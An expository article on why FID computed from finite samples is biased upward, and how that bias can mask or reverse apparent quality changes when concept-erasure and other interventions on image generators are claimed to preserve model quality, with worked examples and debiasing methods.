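# Sample size, estimator bias and false claims of no degradation in generative model evaluations

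## What a claim of no degradation says, and how it is tested with samples

A generative model is a program that has learned from examples to produce new images, text or other data. Developers often change such a model after training, for example by removing its ability to draw a certain subject, compressing its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or adding a watermark to its output. A deliberate change of this kind, to the trained model or to the way it runs, is called an intervention. An intervention usually has a narrow purpose, and its developers usually also claim that the rest of the model's behaviour stayed the same or changed too little to matter. This is called a preservation claim, and the evidence for it is usually a score that barely changed.

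Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) provide a typical case in *Differential Vector Erasure*. They changed how the text-to-image model FLUX runs to stop it from producing nudity. To check the rest of its behaviour, they generated 10,000 images and compared them with 30,000 real photographs from COCO, a public collection of captioned pictures, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), on which a lower score means the two sets are closer. The original model scored 21.32 and the altered one 21.70, and they describe their method as preserving image quality and diversity. Whether the scores support that description depends on what "preserving" means and how reliable a score computed from 10,000 images is.

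### From images to a score

An evaluator cannot inspect every image a model could generate, because there are unlimited prompts and each one produces a different image for each random seed, the number that fixes the noise from which generation starts. The evaluator therefore generates a sample of images and uses it to draw conclusions about the rest. The reference set, the real images used for comparison, is also only a sample of the photographs that could have been included.

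Pixel values are a poor guide to what an image contains, so evaluators use a fixed neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. If an embedding had only two numbers, two beach photographs might become the nearby points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and a kitchen the more distant point (0.1, 0.7). The Inception network, an image classifier, produces 2,048 numbers per image.

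FID compares the average and spread of these embeddings between two sets of images, treating each set as a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions). It is zero when the averages and spreads match, and it increases as they differ more. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. KID does not assume a Gaussian. As with FID, a lower score means the two sets are more alike.

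### What a sample can tell

As a simpler example, suppose a model draws the requested object in 80% of all the images it could produce for some family of prompts. That 80% is the population value, which nobody knows. An evaluator who generates 100 images and finds the object in 77 of them has a sample estimate of 77%.

Another evaluator with 100 fresh images might find 83, and a third 79. The variance of such estimates is their average squared distance from their mean, here 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0016. Its square root, 0.04 or four percentage points, is the standard error, the typical spread of an estimate over repeated samples. With 10,000 images, a hundred times as many, the standard error would be a tenth as large, or 0.4 points.

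A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The first evaluator, who knows only the 77% result, estimates the standard error at 4.2 points, then adds and subtracts about two standard errors to get a range of 69% to 85%. If many evaluators did the same with their own samples, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true 80%.

An estimator can also have bias, which is the difference between its average value over repeated samples and the population value. Suppose two models have exactly the same mean on some scale, and an evaluator's estimate of the gap between them is +0.2 half of the time and −0.2 the other half. These estimates average to zero, the true gap, so they have no bias. If the evaluator reports the square of the estimated gap instead, every sample gives 0.04, although the true value is still zero. The bias is now 0.04 and the variance is zero, so repeating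 the measurement would only make the evaluator more confident in a wrong number.

Something close to this happens with FID. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The distance between the two sets should be about zero, but at 10,000 images the FID estimate was about 8.1, with a standard deviation of less than 0.5 over repeated estimates. KID had settled at zero with far fewer images. A confidence interval based on the spread of those FID estimates would have been narrow and far from the true distance.

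### Four claims under one phrase

"No degradation" can express at least four claims about an altered model:

- It is as close to real data as the original was.
- Its outputs have the same distribution as the original's, so that each kind of image is as frequent as before.
- Its average on some score is the same.
- It gives the same answers to individual prompts.

Zhang and colleagues' two FID scores measure closeness to real data, as do those in an earlier paper that set the pattern for the field, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, until it largely stopped producing nudity. Its FID on 30,000 COCO captions fell from 14.50 to 13.68, which means its images were closer to the COCO photographs than the original model's were. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that because COCO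 is a curated collection without nudity, the removal may itself have moved the model towards the reference set. If so, the score is a net figure, and a gain from the intended change can hide a loss elsewhere. The model did get worse at generating ordinary objects. After a nudity erasure of the same strength, a classifier's accuracy in recognising objects from ten classes in the model's pictures was 7% lower.

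The choice of score can even affect whether a model appears to have moved closer to the reference images or further from them. *All but One* (Hong, Lee and Woo, 2023) tested the same erasure method, ESD, against real COCO images. FID worsened from 13.59 to 14.27, while KID improved from 0.00479 to 0.00421.

To test whether the distribution is the same, an evaluator has to use the original model's images as the reference set. *TRCE* (2025) and *OrthoEraser* (2026) use FID in this way. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) does it with CMMD, a relative of KID that uses a different embedding, on images for 5,000 COCO captions. The score is called FID whichever reference set is used, so two FID scores may not be comparable. For nudity erasure with ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Hong and colleagues' 14.27 is a distance from photographs, whereas the 16.88 in *OrthoEraser*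 is a distance from the original model's images. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), by Kil, Nam and colleagues, also measures from the original model's images and reports 4.91 for ESD. Differences in the number of images, the prompts or the details of the erasure could all account for the gap between 16.88 and 4.91, so neither number means much on its own.

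An unchanged average is a weaker claim, even when the numbers look very precise. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) removed one object class at a time from Stable Diffusion, generated 200 images of each of the nine other classes, and used a classifier to identify their contents. Over the five erasures in the main comparison, average accuracy on the other classes was 98.69% for the original model and 98.68% for the altered ones, a difference of about one image in the 9,000 generated by the altered models. If the images are independent, the standard error is about 0.12 points, so the confidence interval for the altered models runs from roughly 98.4% to 98.9%. Even ignoring sampling error in the original model's accuracy, that interval allows a true loss or gain of 0.2 points. The result is therefore good evidence against a loss of a whole point, but no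 evidence that the true change is 0.01 points.

An average can also stay the same while the distribution changes. Kil and colleagues report the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, alongside the FID from the original model. UCE barely changed the CLIP score (0.269, against 0.268 for the original), but its images had an FID of 11.45 from the original's. ESD lowered the CLIP score to 0.260, but its images stayed much closer to the original's, with an FID of 4.91. Which method preserved the model better depends on whether the claim is about the average score or the distribution of images.

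The claim about individual prompts is the most demanding. If an altered model draws a dog for every cat prompt and a cat for every dog prompt, and the test has equal numbers of each, the pool of images can be the same as before. FID and KID would then miss the fault, because neither uses the prompts. Hong and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 objects with the same seeds before and after each intervention and compared the images pair by pair with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. Across five erasure methods, FID stayed between 13.19 and 14.27, while SSIM ranged from 0.231, for ESD, to 0.762. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) also reports SSIM and LPIPS, a perceptual distance between two images, alongside FID.

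A low SSIM may not indicate damage. SSIM falls even when the altered model draws an equally good picture of the same object in a different place, and a user who enters a prompt once never sees the picture the original model would have made. Hong and colleagues argue that the original model is the standard, so any unintended departure from it counts against the intervention. This is reasonable for users who rely on reproducing earlier outputs, but rather strict for others.

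### Equally close to the data, far from each other

Two models with the same distribution of outputs are equally close to the data and have the same average on any score computed image by image. But models can be equally close to the data and have the same average on a given score while their distributions differ, as a very small example shows.

Let the embedding be a single number. The real data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, the original model's outputs one with mean +1, and the altered model's outputs one with mean −1. All three have variance 1. By the definition of FID that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, the terms for spread cancel when the variances are equal, and only the squared difference between the means remains. Then:

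- from the data to the original model, FID is (0 − 1)² = 1;
- from the data to the altered model, FID is (0 + 1)² = 1;
- from the original to the altered model, FID is (1 + 1)² = 4.

A before-and-after table would show a score of 1 for both models. If the number measured in each picture were its brightness, about 84% of the original model's pictures would be brighter than the average photograph, and about 84% of the altered model's would be darker. The scores are exact population values, so a larger sample would not change them.

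The same reasoning limits what the FLUX scores can show. The square root of FID behaves like an ordinary distance, so two models cannot be further apart than the sum of their distances from a common reference point. The square roots of 21.32 and 21.70 are about 4.62 and 4.66, which add up to 9.28, and the square of 9.28 is about 86. The two reported scores are therefore compatible with an FID between the original and the altered model of anything from nearly 0 to 86. The true figure is presumably nowhere near 86, but that inference rests on how the method works rather than on the two scores. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and corrects the generation only when it heads towards the erased concept.

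### Where a claim can fail

A preservation claim can be wrong because the estimate behind it is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same two versions of FLUX from 480 images instead of 10,000, the original scored 115.27 and the altered model 108.99. Both scores are about five times as high as before, and the altered model now has the better one. At least one of these orderings must be wrong about the population values, but a reader cannot tell which from the scores alone.

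A claim of no degradation can also go wrong when the estimate is good but the inference drawn from it is not. *FADE* (2025), another work on concept removal, explains that a lower FID means outputs closer to real images and adds that this "typically means minimal degradation". The +1 and −1 models show how that inference can fail. A related mistake is to treat an undetected difference as no difference. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that some of their main experiments lack error bars and that they report no formal significance test. Such a test would not have settled the matter, because a nonsignificant result may only mean that there were too few images to detect a difference. Showing that two models perform the same requires an equivalence test, which starts from a stated limit on how large a change can be before it matters.

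## Why FID computed from a finite sample is too high

FID computed from a finite sample of images is on average higher than its population value, and the excess can be many times larger than the random variation between samples. A limit on how much a score may change is of little use if the score's error is larger than the limit, and FID is prone to errors this large.

### The formula and its usual computation

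FID describes each set of embeddings by its mean and its covariance matrix. The covariance matrix is a square table with the variance of each feature on the diagonal; the other entries show how each pair of features varies together. Let μ and A be the mean and covariance of the reference set, and ν and B those of the model's images. Then

FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2·Tr(√(√A · B · √A))

Here √A is the matrix that gives A when multiplied by itself, and the trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

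The first term is the squared distance between the two means. Tr(A) and Tr(B) are the total variances of the two sets. The last term is large when the two sets spread out in the same directions, so subtracting it lowers the distance. With a single feature, whose standard deviation is a in one set and b in the other, the formula becomes (μ − ν)² + a² + b² − 2ab. This equals (μ − ν)² + (a − b)², the squared gap between the means plus the squared gap between the standard deviations. FID depends only on the means and covariances, so no other difference between the two distributions affects it.

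In practice, evaluators use the plug-in estimator, which puts the sample mean and sample covariance of the generated images' 2,048 Inception features into the FID formula. The reference statistics are often computed once from a public dataset and then reused. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) describes 50,000 generated images as the common choice and cites other work that uses 10,000. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. With 50,000 images the error in each entry is small, but FID accumulates the errors from all of them.

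### Where the bias comes from

Suppose the reference and the model both have mean 0 and variance 1 on a single feature, so the true FID is 0. Suppose also that the sample variance is 0.8 half of the time and 1.2 the other half. The sample variance is then correct on average, but its square root averages 0.995 (the mean of 0.894 and 1.095) instead of 1. FID subtracts twice this square root, so it subtracts too little on average, and the estimates average about 0.010 instead of 0. More generally, Bińkowski and colleagues point out that when the true FID is 0, the estimate cannot be negative, so any random variation pushes its average above 0.

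FID computed from a finite sample is too high whether or not the generated distribution matches the real one. The square root curve bends downwards, so the average of square roots is lower than the square root of the average, whatever the true variance. The same holds for the matrix square root in the full formula. For Gaussian data, Chen and colleagues write the bias as the sum of a term from the sample mean and a term from the sample covariance, neither of which can be negative.

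A simple case shows how large the bias can be. Let the reference be a known standard Gaussian in d dimensions, with mean 0 and covariance I, the identity matrix. Let the model be a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance s²I, which means that every feature has standard deviation s and no two features are correlated. The true FID is d(1 − s)². An evaluator who draws n images can follow the error through the formula:

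1. The sample covariance is s²(I + H), where H is a matrix of random errors that average to zero.
2. Because A = I, the covariance part of the estimate is d + s²·Tr(I + H) − 2s·Tr(√(I + H)).
3. When H is small, √(I + H) ≈ I + H/2 − H²/8, just as √(1 + h) ≈ 1 + h/2 − h²/8 for a single number.
4. Substituting this gives d(1 − s)² + (s² − s)·Tr(H) + (s/4)·Tr(H²).
5. Tr(H) averages to zero. Tr(H²) is the sum of the squares of all the entries of H. There are d(d − 1) entries off the diagonal, each with variance about 1/n, and d entries on it, each with variance about 2/n, so the sum averages about d(d + 1)/n.

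The covariance part is therefore too high by about s·d(d + 1)/(4n). The sample mean adds a smaller error. Each of its d entries has variance s²/n, and FID squares and adds them, which contributes s²·d/n. In total:

bias ≈ s·d(d + 1)/(4n) + s²·d/n

With s = 1 and d = 2,048, this comes to about 21 for 50,000 images and about 105 for 10,000, although the true FID is 0. Nearly all of this bias comes from the covariance.

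Unlike the embeddings in this illustration, real embeddings are not isotropic. Their features are correlated, and they vary much more in some directions than in others. In the expansion by Chen and colleagues, if the data are Gaussian and the model matches the reference, each pair of directions with variances λᵢ and λⱼ adds λᵢλⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), divided by n, to the bias. This fraction is smaller than either variance, so directions with almost no variation add almost nothing. On real ImageNet models, the plug-in error at 50,000 images was about 0.6 rather than 21.

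The expansion also requires H to be small, which it isn't when there are fewer images than features. A sample of 480 images has no variation in at least 1,569 of the 2,048 dimensions. This is one likely reason both versions of FLUX scored above 100 on 480 images but about 21 on 10,000.

### Large error, small spread

Chen and colleagues prove how the bias and variance of the plug-in estimator grow when the embeddings are Gaussian and the reference is known. With the scale of the features held fixed, the bias is of order d²/n in the worst case, and the variance is at most of order d/n + d²/n². When n is larger than d, the standard deviation is at most of order √(d/n). Quadrupling the number of features can therefore multiply the bias by sixteen but the standard deviation by only about two. The bias grows faster with d because it is a sum of about d² squared errors, which are all positive,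 while the random variation comes mostly from errors that can be positive or negative and partly cancel.

They tested this on the isotropic case with 5,000 dimensions, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5. Over 50 trials the plug-in estimates averaged 37.86, with a standard deviation of 0.014, so the bias was 32.9, more than 2,300 standard deviations. The formula above predicts a bias of 32.7 when s in the covariance term is replaced by the product of the two standard deviations, here about 0.52, because the reference is not a standard Gaussian.

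Image generators show a similarly narrow spread. Chong and Forsyth computed FID 50 times from 50,000 images for each of five models, with standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.06. An error bar of ± 0.05 on such a score does not include the bias. The bias depends on each model's covariance, so an evaluator cannot assume that it is the same for an altered model as for the original.

### Why no estimator is unbiased for every model

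Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no formula for estimating FID from a finite sample is exactly right on average for all distributions. A model with a single feature is enough to see why.

Suppose the feature equals 1 in a share p of the model's images and 0 in the rest, and the reference has mean 0 and variance 1. The model's mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so the true FID is 1 + p − 2√(p(1 − p)). An estimator based on n images assigns a number to each sequence of n zeros and ones. A sequence with k ones has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The estimator's average is the sum of the assigned numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its sequence, so it is a polynomial in p. The true FID is not a polynomial, because √(p(1 − p)) becomes infinitely steep as p approaches 0 and no polynomial does. An estimator can therefore be unbiased for some values of p but not for all of them.

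The theorem still allows two kinds of correction. Chong and Forsyth point out that the bias can be made very small, because a polynomial can approximate the square root curve as closely as one likes. An exact correction can also exist for a narrower family of distributions. For a single Gaussian feature, the sample standard deviation is too low on average by a factor that depends only on n, so dividing by that factor removes the bias. Practical corrections either leave a small bias or rely on the embeddings being roughly Gaussian.

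### Extrapolating to an infinite sample

Chong and Forsyth note that FID is a smooth function of averages. If an average over N images has a random error ξ, a Taylor expansion of the function contains a term in ξ, which averages to zero, and a term in ξ², which averages to a constant divided by N. The expected score is therefore the true FID plus K/N, plus smaller terms in higher powers of 1/N. K is unknown and differs between models, but one can eliminate it by measuring FID at several sample sizes.

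Their method, FID-infinity, estimates the FID of an infinite sample. The evaluator generates 50,000 images once and computes their embeddings. For each of 15 sample sizes N, evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000, the evaluator shuffles the pool, takes N embeddings and computes FID. The evaluator then fits a straight line to the 15 scores against 1/N and uses its value at 1/N = 0 as the estimate.

The simplest version, which Chen and colleagues analyse, needs only two sizes. The evaluator splits N images into one group of N/3 and another of 2N/3, and computes

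2·FID(2N/3) − FID(N/3)

The bias is 3K/N in the smaller group and 1.5K/N in the larger one. Doubling the larger group's FID and subtracting the smaller group's cancels the K term, whatever K is, and leaves the true FID.

The method works only if the terms beyond K/N are negligible. The combination turns a term of the form K₂/N² into −4.5·K₂/N² instead of cancelling it, so if K₂ is positive, the method overcorrects and the result is too low. In the isotropic example the second term is about s·d³/(32n²), so with 2,048 features, s = 1 and N = 30,000, the combination gives about −1.3 when the true FID is 0. This error is easy to spot because a distance cannot be negative, but it would be hard to notice if the true FID were 10 and the estimate were 8.7.

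Chong and Forsyth tested the straight-line assumption by using 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000. Over 50 runs, the predictions were close to the measured value. This is good evidence, but 100,000 images are only halfway from 50,000 to infinity on the 1/N scale, and the FID at infinity cannot be measured. The isotropic experiment was a harsher test because the true value was known. When the smallest subsets contained 5,000 samples in 5,000 dimensions, FID-infinity averaged −9.13, although the true distance was 5.

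Extrapolation also adds variance, because it multiplies noisy scores by weights such as 2 and −1. If the two groups of images are separate and the variance of each score is proportional to one over its sample size, the two-size combination has nine times the variance of a plug-in estimate from all N images, and three times the standard error. The 15-size version, which reuses one pool of images, adds much less. Chen and colleagues calculate that its variance is about 1.34 times that of the plug-in estimate, which makes the standard error 16% larger. Chong and Forsyth reduce the variance further by choosing the generator's random inputs from a Sobol sequence, a set of points that covers the input space more evenly than independent draws. For one of their models, this lowered the standard deviation of the 50,000-image FID from 0.058 to 0.044.

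### Higher-order extrapolation

If the 1/N² term is the problem, an evaluator can remove it in the same way, using three subsets of sizes N, N/2 and N/3 from one pool. The combination 3·FID(N) − 3·FID(N/2) + FID(N/3) cancels both the 1/N and the 1/N² terms. However, the larger weights increase the variance, which is about twelve times that of the plug-in estimate if the evaluator shuffles the pool separately for each subset.

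Chen and colleagues' Variance-Aware Linear Extrapolation (VALE) is designed to limit the variance that extrapolation adds. It fits a polynomial of order k in 1/N to the scores from many subset sizes, and gives the larger subsets more weight because their scores are less noisy. With 15 suitably spaced sizes, second-order VALE has about 1.47 times the variance of the plug-in estimator, so its standard error is about 21% larger. First-order VALE, which is FID-infinity with the new weights, has about 1.14 times the plug-in estimator's variance on the original 15 sizes.

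For Gaussian data, the remaining bias is of order dᵏ⁺²/nᵏ⁺¹, which is d³/n² for FID-infinity and d⁴/n³ for second-order VALE. A higher order therefore helps only when n is well above d, and all of these methods assume that even the smallest subset is large enough for the expansion to hold. In the ImageNet experiments, the noise in ordinary extrapolation also grew rapidly beyond the fourth order.

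### Relative Taylor Debiasing

The extrapolation methods cancel the bias after it arises. Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), also by Chen and colleagues, avoids squaring a noisy estimate, the step that creates most of the bias.

The evaluator first sets aside part of the sample, the pilot, and computes a rough covariance matrix from it. The true covariance differs from this pilot matrix by an unknown relative error E. FID can then be written as a series with a term that the pilot matrix determines exactly, a term proportional to E, a term quadratic in E, and so on. The evaluator can estimate E from the remaining images, but squaring that estimate would also square its noise. RTD therefore splits the remaining images into two groups, estimates E separately in each, and multiplies the two estimates. The errors in the two groups are independent, so their product averages to zero.

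In the earlier example of two models with equal means, squaring an estimated gap of ±0.2 always gave 0.04. The product of two independent estimates of the gap is +0.04 half of the time and −0.04 the other half, so its average is zero, which is correct. RTD estimates the cubic part from three groups and the fourth-order part from four. It stops after a number of terms that grows only with the logarithm of d.

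For Gaussian embeddings, Chen and colleagues prove that the error of RTD is of order √(d/n), and that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the isotropic experiment, RTD averaged 4.90 when the true value was 5. Its standard deviation was 0.116, about eight times that of the plug-in estimator, but this increase is small compared with the error of 33 that RTD removes.

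The guarantee requires a pilot sample large enough to make E small, and its proof applies to Gaussian data. Inception features are not Gaussian, since they are never negative and, as Bińkowski and colleagues note, about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the corrections work on real images.

### Errors on ImageNet models

Chen and colleagues generated 550,000 images with each of seven image generators trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The population FID of these models is unknown, so the researchers used the RTD estimate from the first 300,000 images in its place. They applied each estimator to separate blocks of the remaining images. The table gives the median absolute error over five blocks, averaged over the seven models, for Inception features and for DINOv2, a newer embedding with 1,024 features.

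| Estimator | Inception, 10,000 images | Inception, 50,000 images | DINOv2, 10,000 images | DINOv2, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 3.588 | 0.629 | 40.557 | 6.943 |
| FID-infinity | 0.211 | 0.135 | 2.722 | 1.582 |
| VALE, first order | 0.223 | 0.123 | 2.273 | 1.549 |
| VALE, second order | 0.137 | 0.105 | 4.705 | 1.257 |
| VALE, third order | 1.014 | 0.115 | 20.916 | 1.468 |
| RTD | 101.592 | 0.079 | 20.571 | 1.357 |

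The plug-in error is large compared with the distances being measured. With Inception features, the stand-in value for one of the seven models was only 0.33, and a typical plug-in error at 50,000 images is nearly twice that. FID-infinity at 10,000 images was about three times as accurate as the plug-in estimator at 50,000. Every correction took under two seconds to compute at 50,000 images, far less time than generating the images.

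RTD was the most accurate method for Inception at 50,000 images and by far the worst at 10,000. Its pilot used 60% of the sample, which at 10,000 meant about 6,000 images for 2,048 features. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is too few to stabilise the higher terms of the series. They recommend RTD at 50,000 images and second-order VALE at 10,000. The advice to use second-order VALE suits Inception better than the other embeddings. At 10,000 images, first-order VALE had about half the error of second-order VALE on both DINOv2 and CLIP features (0.100 against 0.243 on CLIP).

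The stand-in values are estimates, and using RTD to produce them might favour RTD. However, for Inception at 50,000 images, RTD still had the lowest error when the stand-in came from FID-infinity or the plug-in estimator. The small errors in the table are harder to interpret. Between 20,000 and 50,000 images, the error of FID-infinity on Inception features fell only from 0.159 to 0.135. Its typical error was about 0.037 on random sets of 50,000 images from the pool that supplied the stand-in. Some of the remaining 0.1 or so may therefore come from a difference between the two pools of images rather than from the estimators.

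### When the reference is also a sample

Chen and colleagues treat the reference statistics as known exactly, which is reasonable when every evaluation uses the same fixed set of photographs. This assumption does not hold when testing whether an altered model kept the original's distribution, because the reference images are then a sample from the original model and add their own bias. In the isotropic example with s = 1, a reference sample of the same size doubles the leading bias, so the FID between two separate samples of 10,000 images from one unaltered model would be about 210.

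Generating more images from the altered model, or extrapolating over its sample size alone, would leave the half of that bias that comes from the reference sample. The Taylor argument suggests reducing both samples together and extrapolating over their common size, which should remove the leading bias term from both. Chen and colleagues do not analyze the two-sample case, so their error guarantees do not extend to it.

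## When bias hides or reverses a before-and-after difference

Evaluators who know that FID is biased often defend a before-and-after comparison on the grounds that they scored both models with the same number of images. If the bias adds the same amount to both scores, it cancels in the subtraction, and the difference is right even though neither score is. To see when this happens, let F₁ and F₂ be the true FIDs of the original and the altered model, and let K₁/n and K₂/n be the leading parts of their biases at n images. Then, on average,

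measured change ≈ (F₂ − F₁) + (K₂ − K₁)/n

K depends on the covariance, which an intervention can change, so K₂ can differ from K₁ even when both models are evaluated with the same n.

### Evidence that the bias differs between models

Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against 1/N for several image generators. Each model's points lay close to a straight line with slope K, and K varied widely between models. Most of these models had learned to produce different kinds of image, so the comparison is weak evidence about two versions of one model. A closer case is a pair of DCGANs, an early type of image generator, with the same architecture but separate training runs. Their lines crossed, so which had the better FID depended on the number of images. Chong and Forsyth concluded that nobody should compare generators by FID at a fixed sample size.

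That advice may be too strict for interventions. A lightly altered model probably resembles its original more than two separately trained models resemble each other, so the K values of the altered model and its original should differ less. But the true change is probably small too, so a small difference in bias is enough to hide it.

Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case in which the true distances are known. They drew samples with 2,048 features each from Gaussians and replaced every negative value with zero, which imitates Inception embeddings fairly well. The true FID was about 1123.0 for model 1 and 1114.8 for model 2, so model 2 was closer to the reference. With 50,000 samples from each, the estimates averaged 1133.7 for model 1 and 1136.2 for model 2, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5, and they ranked the models in the wrong order in all 100 trials. With 100,000 samples,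 the averages were 1128.0 and 1126.4, and the order was right in all 100 trials.

The bias at 50,000 samples was therefore 10.7 for model 1 and 21.4 for model 2. This difference in bias, also 10.7, outweighed the true gap of 8.2. Most of it arises because model 1's features vary less than the reference's, while model 2's vary more. For model 1, whose features are independent, the isotropic bias formula gives 10.6, close to the simulated 10.7.

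### A less diverse model can score better

Bińkowski and colleagues also show that bias can reverse the order of two models even with a single Gaussian feature. Let the reference have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A perfect model has the same distribution and a true FID of 0, while a narrower model with standard deviation 0.9 has a true FID of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. With 10 samples from each model, their formula gives an average estimate of 0.155 for the perfect model and 0.140 for the narrower one. FID squares sampling error, and the narrower model has less of it. This lowers the narrower model's average estimate by more than its mismatch with the reference raises it.

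The same thing happens on a larger scale in the isotropic example with 2,048 features. Suppose the original model matches the reference exactly (s = 1), and an intervention makes its outputs slightly less diverse, so that every feature has standard deviation s = 0.98. The true FID rises from 0 to 2,048 × 0.02² = 0.82. Adding the bias from the formula, s·d(d + 1)/(4n) + s²·d/n, gives these average scores:

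| | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | True FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, s = 1 | 105.1 | 21.0 | 0 |
| Altered model, s = 0.98 | 103.8 | 21.4 | 0.82 |
| Change | −1.3 | +0.4 | +0.82 |

At 10,000 images, the altered model's bias is about 2.1 lower than the original's, so the measured FID improves by 1.3 although the model has become worse. At 50,000 images, the biases differ by only 0.42, and the measured rise is about half the true one. At roughly 25,700 images, the lower bias cancels the true rise, and an evaluator would find no change. The next term of the expansion adds about 2.7 to both scores at 10,000 images and leaves the change at −1.3. Since each score has a standard deviation of only about 0.1, repeating the evaluation would nearly always give the same wrong sign.

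With 10,000 images, any uniform narrowing of less than about 5% would improve the score. With 50,000 images, the limit is about 1%.

Real embeddings are not isotropic, but the effect has the same direction for any covariance. Let T be the total variance of the reference, and let b be the bias from the covariance term for a model that matches it. If an intervention shrinks all the embeddings towards their mean by a factor s, the true FID becomes (1 − s)²·T and the covariance bias becomes s·b. The score therefore improves whenever the shrinkage, 1 − s, is smaller than about b/T.

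The size of the effect depends on the covariance. Chen and colleagues found an average plug-in error of 3.6 for Inception features at 10,000 images, compared with 105 in the isotropic example. If b were 3.6, a 2% shrinkage would lower the bias by only 0.07.

The example also assumes that the original is perfect and that the intervention changes only the spread. A real intervention may move the mean of the embeddings, which raises FID without reducing the bias. If an intervention makes the outputs more diverse, the bias exaggerates the rise in FID instead of hiding it. With s = 1.02, the true FID again rises by 0.82, but the measured rise at 10,000 images is about 2.9.

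### When the bias nearly cancels

*Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) offers evidence for the common defence. It compares ways of running image generators and computes FID for the same settings with both 50,000 and 25,000 images. Halving the sample raised FID by 0.66 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across settings, and the ranking stayed the same.

A bias of K/n doubles when n is halved, so the rise of 0.66 is also an estimate of the bias at 50,000 images. The bias was therefore similar across the settings, but not identical. Part of the standard deviation of 0.16 must be sampling noise. The bias is five times as large at 10,000 images, so if most of the 0.16 reflects differences in K, the bias would vary between settings with a standard deviation of up to 0.8. Models several points apart could still be ranked, but this variation is too large to support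 a claim that FID rose by only 0.38.

### The FLUX case at two sample sizes

Zhang and colleagues report FID at both 480 and 10,000 images for three erasures, including the nudity erasure. They do so for their own method, Differential Vector Erasure (DVE), and for EraseAnything, an earlier erasure method for FLUX. The unaltered FLUX scored 115.27 with 480 images and 21.32 with 10,000. The table shows each altered model's score minus the unaltered model's, so a negative number means an apparent improvement.

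| Erased concept | Method | Change, 480 images | Change, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | DVE | −6.28 | +0.38 |
| Nudity | EraseAnything | +1.81 | +0.43 |
| Church | DVE | −2.67 | +0.85 |
| Church | EraseAnything | −0.86 | +2.54 |
| Van Gogh style | DVE | −1.17 | +1.07 |
| Van Gogh style | EraseAnything | +2.70 | +2.09 |

For all three DVE erasures, the altered model looks better than the original at 480 images and worse at 10,000. The before-and-after difference also changes sign for EraseAnything's removal of churches.

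Zhang and colleagues reply that the lower scores at larger samples follow from how FID works, and that the conclusion about methods is the same, since DVE has a lower FID than EraseAnything in every pair. They add that they averaged FID over 12 concepts in their object experiments, which reduces the variance from small samples. The ranking of the two methods is stable, but a preservation claim compares an altered model with its original, and that comparison changed. Averaging over concepts reduces random variation but leaves the bias in place. The gap between the methods is also unstable. For nudity, DVE's lead shrank from 8.09 points to 0.05.

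A difference in bias could account for the reversal. Going from 10,000 images to 480 raised the unaltered model's score by 94 points. If bias is proportional to spread, as it is under uniform shrinkage, a model whose embeddings were about 7% less spread out would gain enough at 480 images to explain the nudity result. Other causes may contribute:

- Sampling noise is larger at 480 images. Scaling up the standard deviations that Chong and Forsyth measured at 50,000 images gives about 0.5 per score, and the true figure could be higher with fewer images than features. Noise might explain the change of −1.17, but probably not the one of −6.28.
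- The 480 prompts are a different set from the 10,000, and an intervention may affect some prompts more than others.
- Zhang and colleagues took the unaltered model's score of 21.32 from the EraseAnything paper. A difference in procedure between the two groups could therefore have shifted the changes in the last column, except the +0.43 for EraseAnything's nudity erasure, because both scores behind that figure come from the same paper.

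The 480-image FID score was also a poor measure of damage. When Zhang and colleagues used DVE to erase three objects at once, FID improved from 115.27 to 106.94, but a classifier's accuracy on the objects it was not meant to erase fell from 88.3% to 71.7%.

A larger sample does not always turn an apparent gain into a loss. On another model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the strongest DVE setting lowered FID from 22.94 to 19.66 at 10,000 images. That drop is nearly as large as the bias Chen and colleagues typically found at this sample size. If the bias is similar here, lower diversity alone is unlikely to explain the drop, and the altered model's images probably moved closer to the COCO photographs.

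### Sample sizes in concept-removal papers

Concept-removal research has no standard sample size. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) describes 30,000 or 10,000 COCO captions as the usual choice for checking general quality. Gandikota and colleagues used 30,000. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) also uses 30,000 and reports KID as well as FID. *HyperErase* (2026) uses 10,000. Zhang and colleagues defend their sample of 480 partly by citing two earlier papers that used 1,000.

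The sample size can also vary within a paper. Sun and colleagues computed FID from 10,000 prompts after erasing artistic styles, but from 1,000 after erasing nudity. SPEED, one of the methods they compared with their own, scored about 7.5 in the first test and 37.8 in the second. Nudity erasure may do more damage, but the smaller sample would raise the score even if the damage were the same. The tables leave the unaltered model's FID blank, so there is no baseline for separating the two effects.

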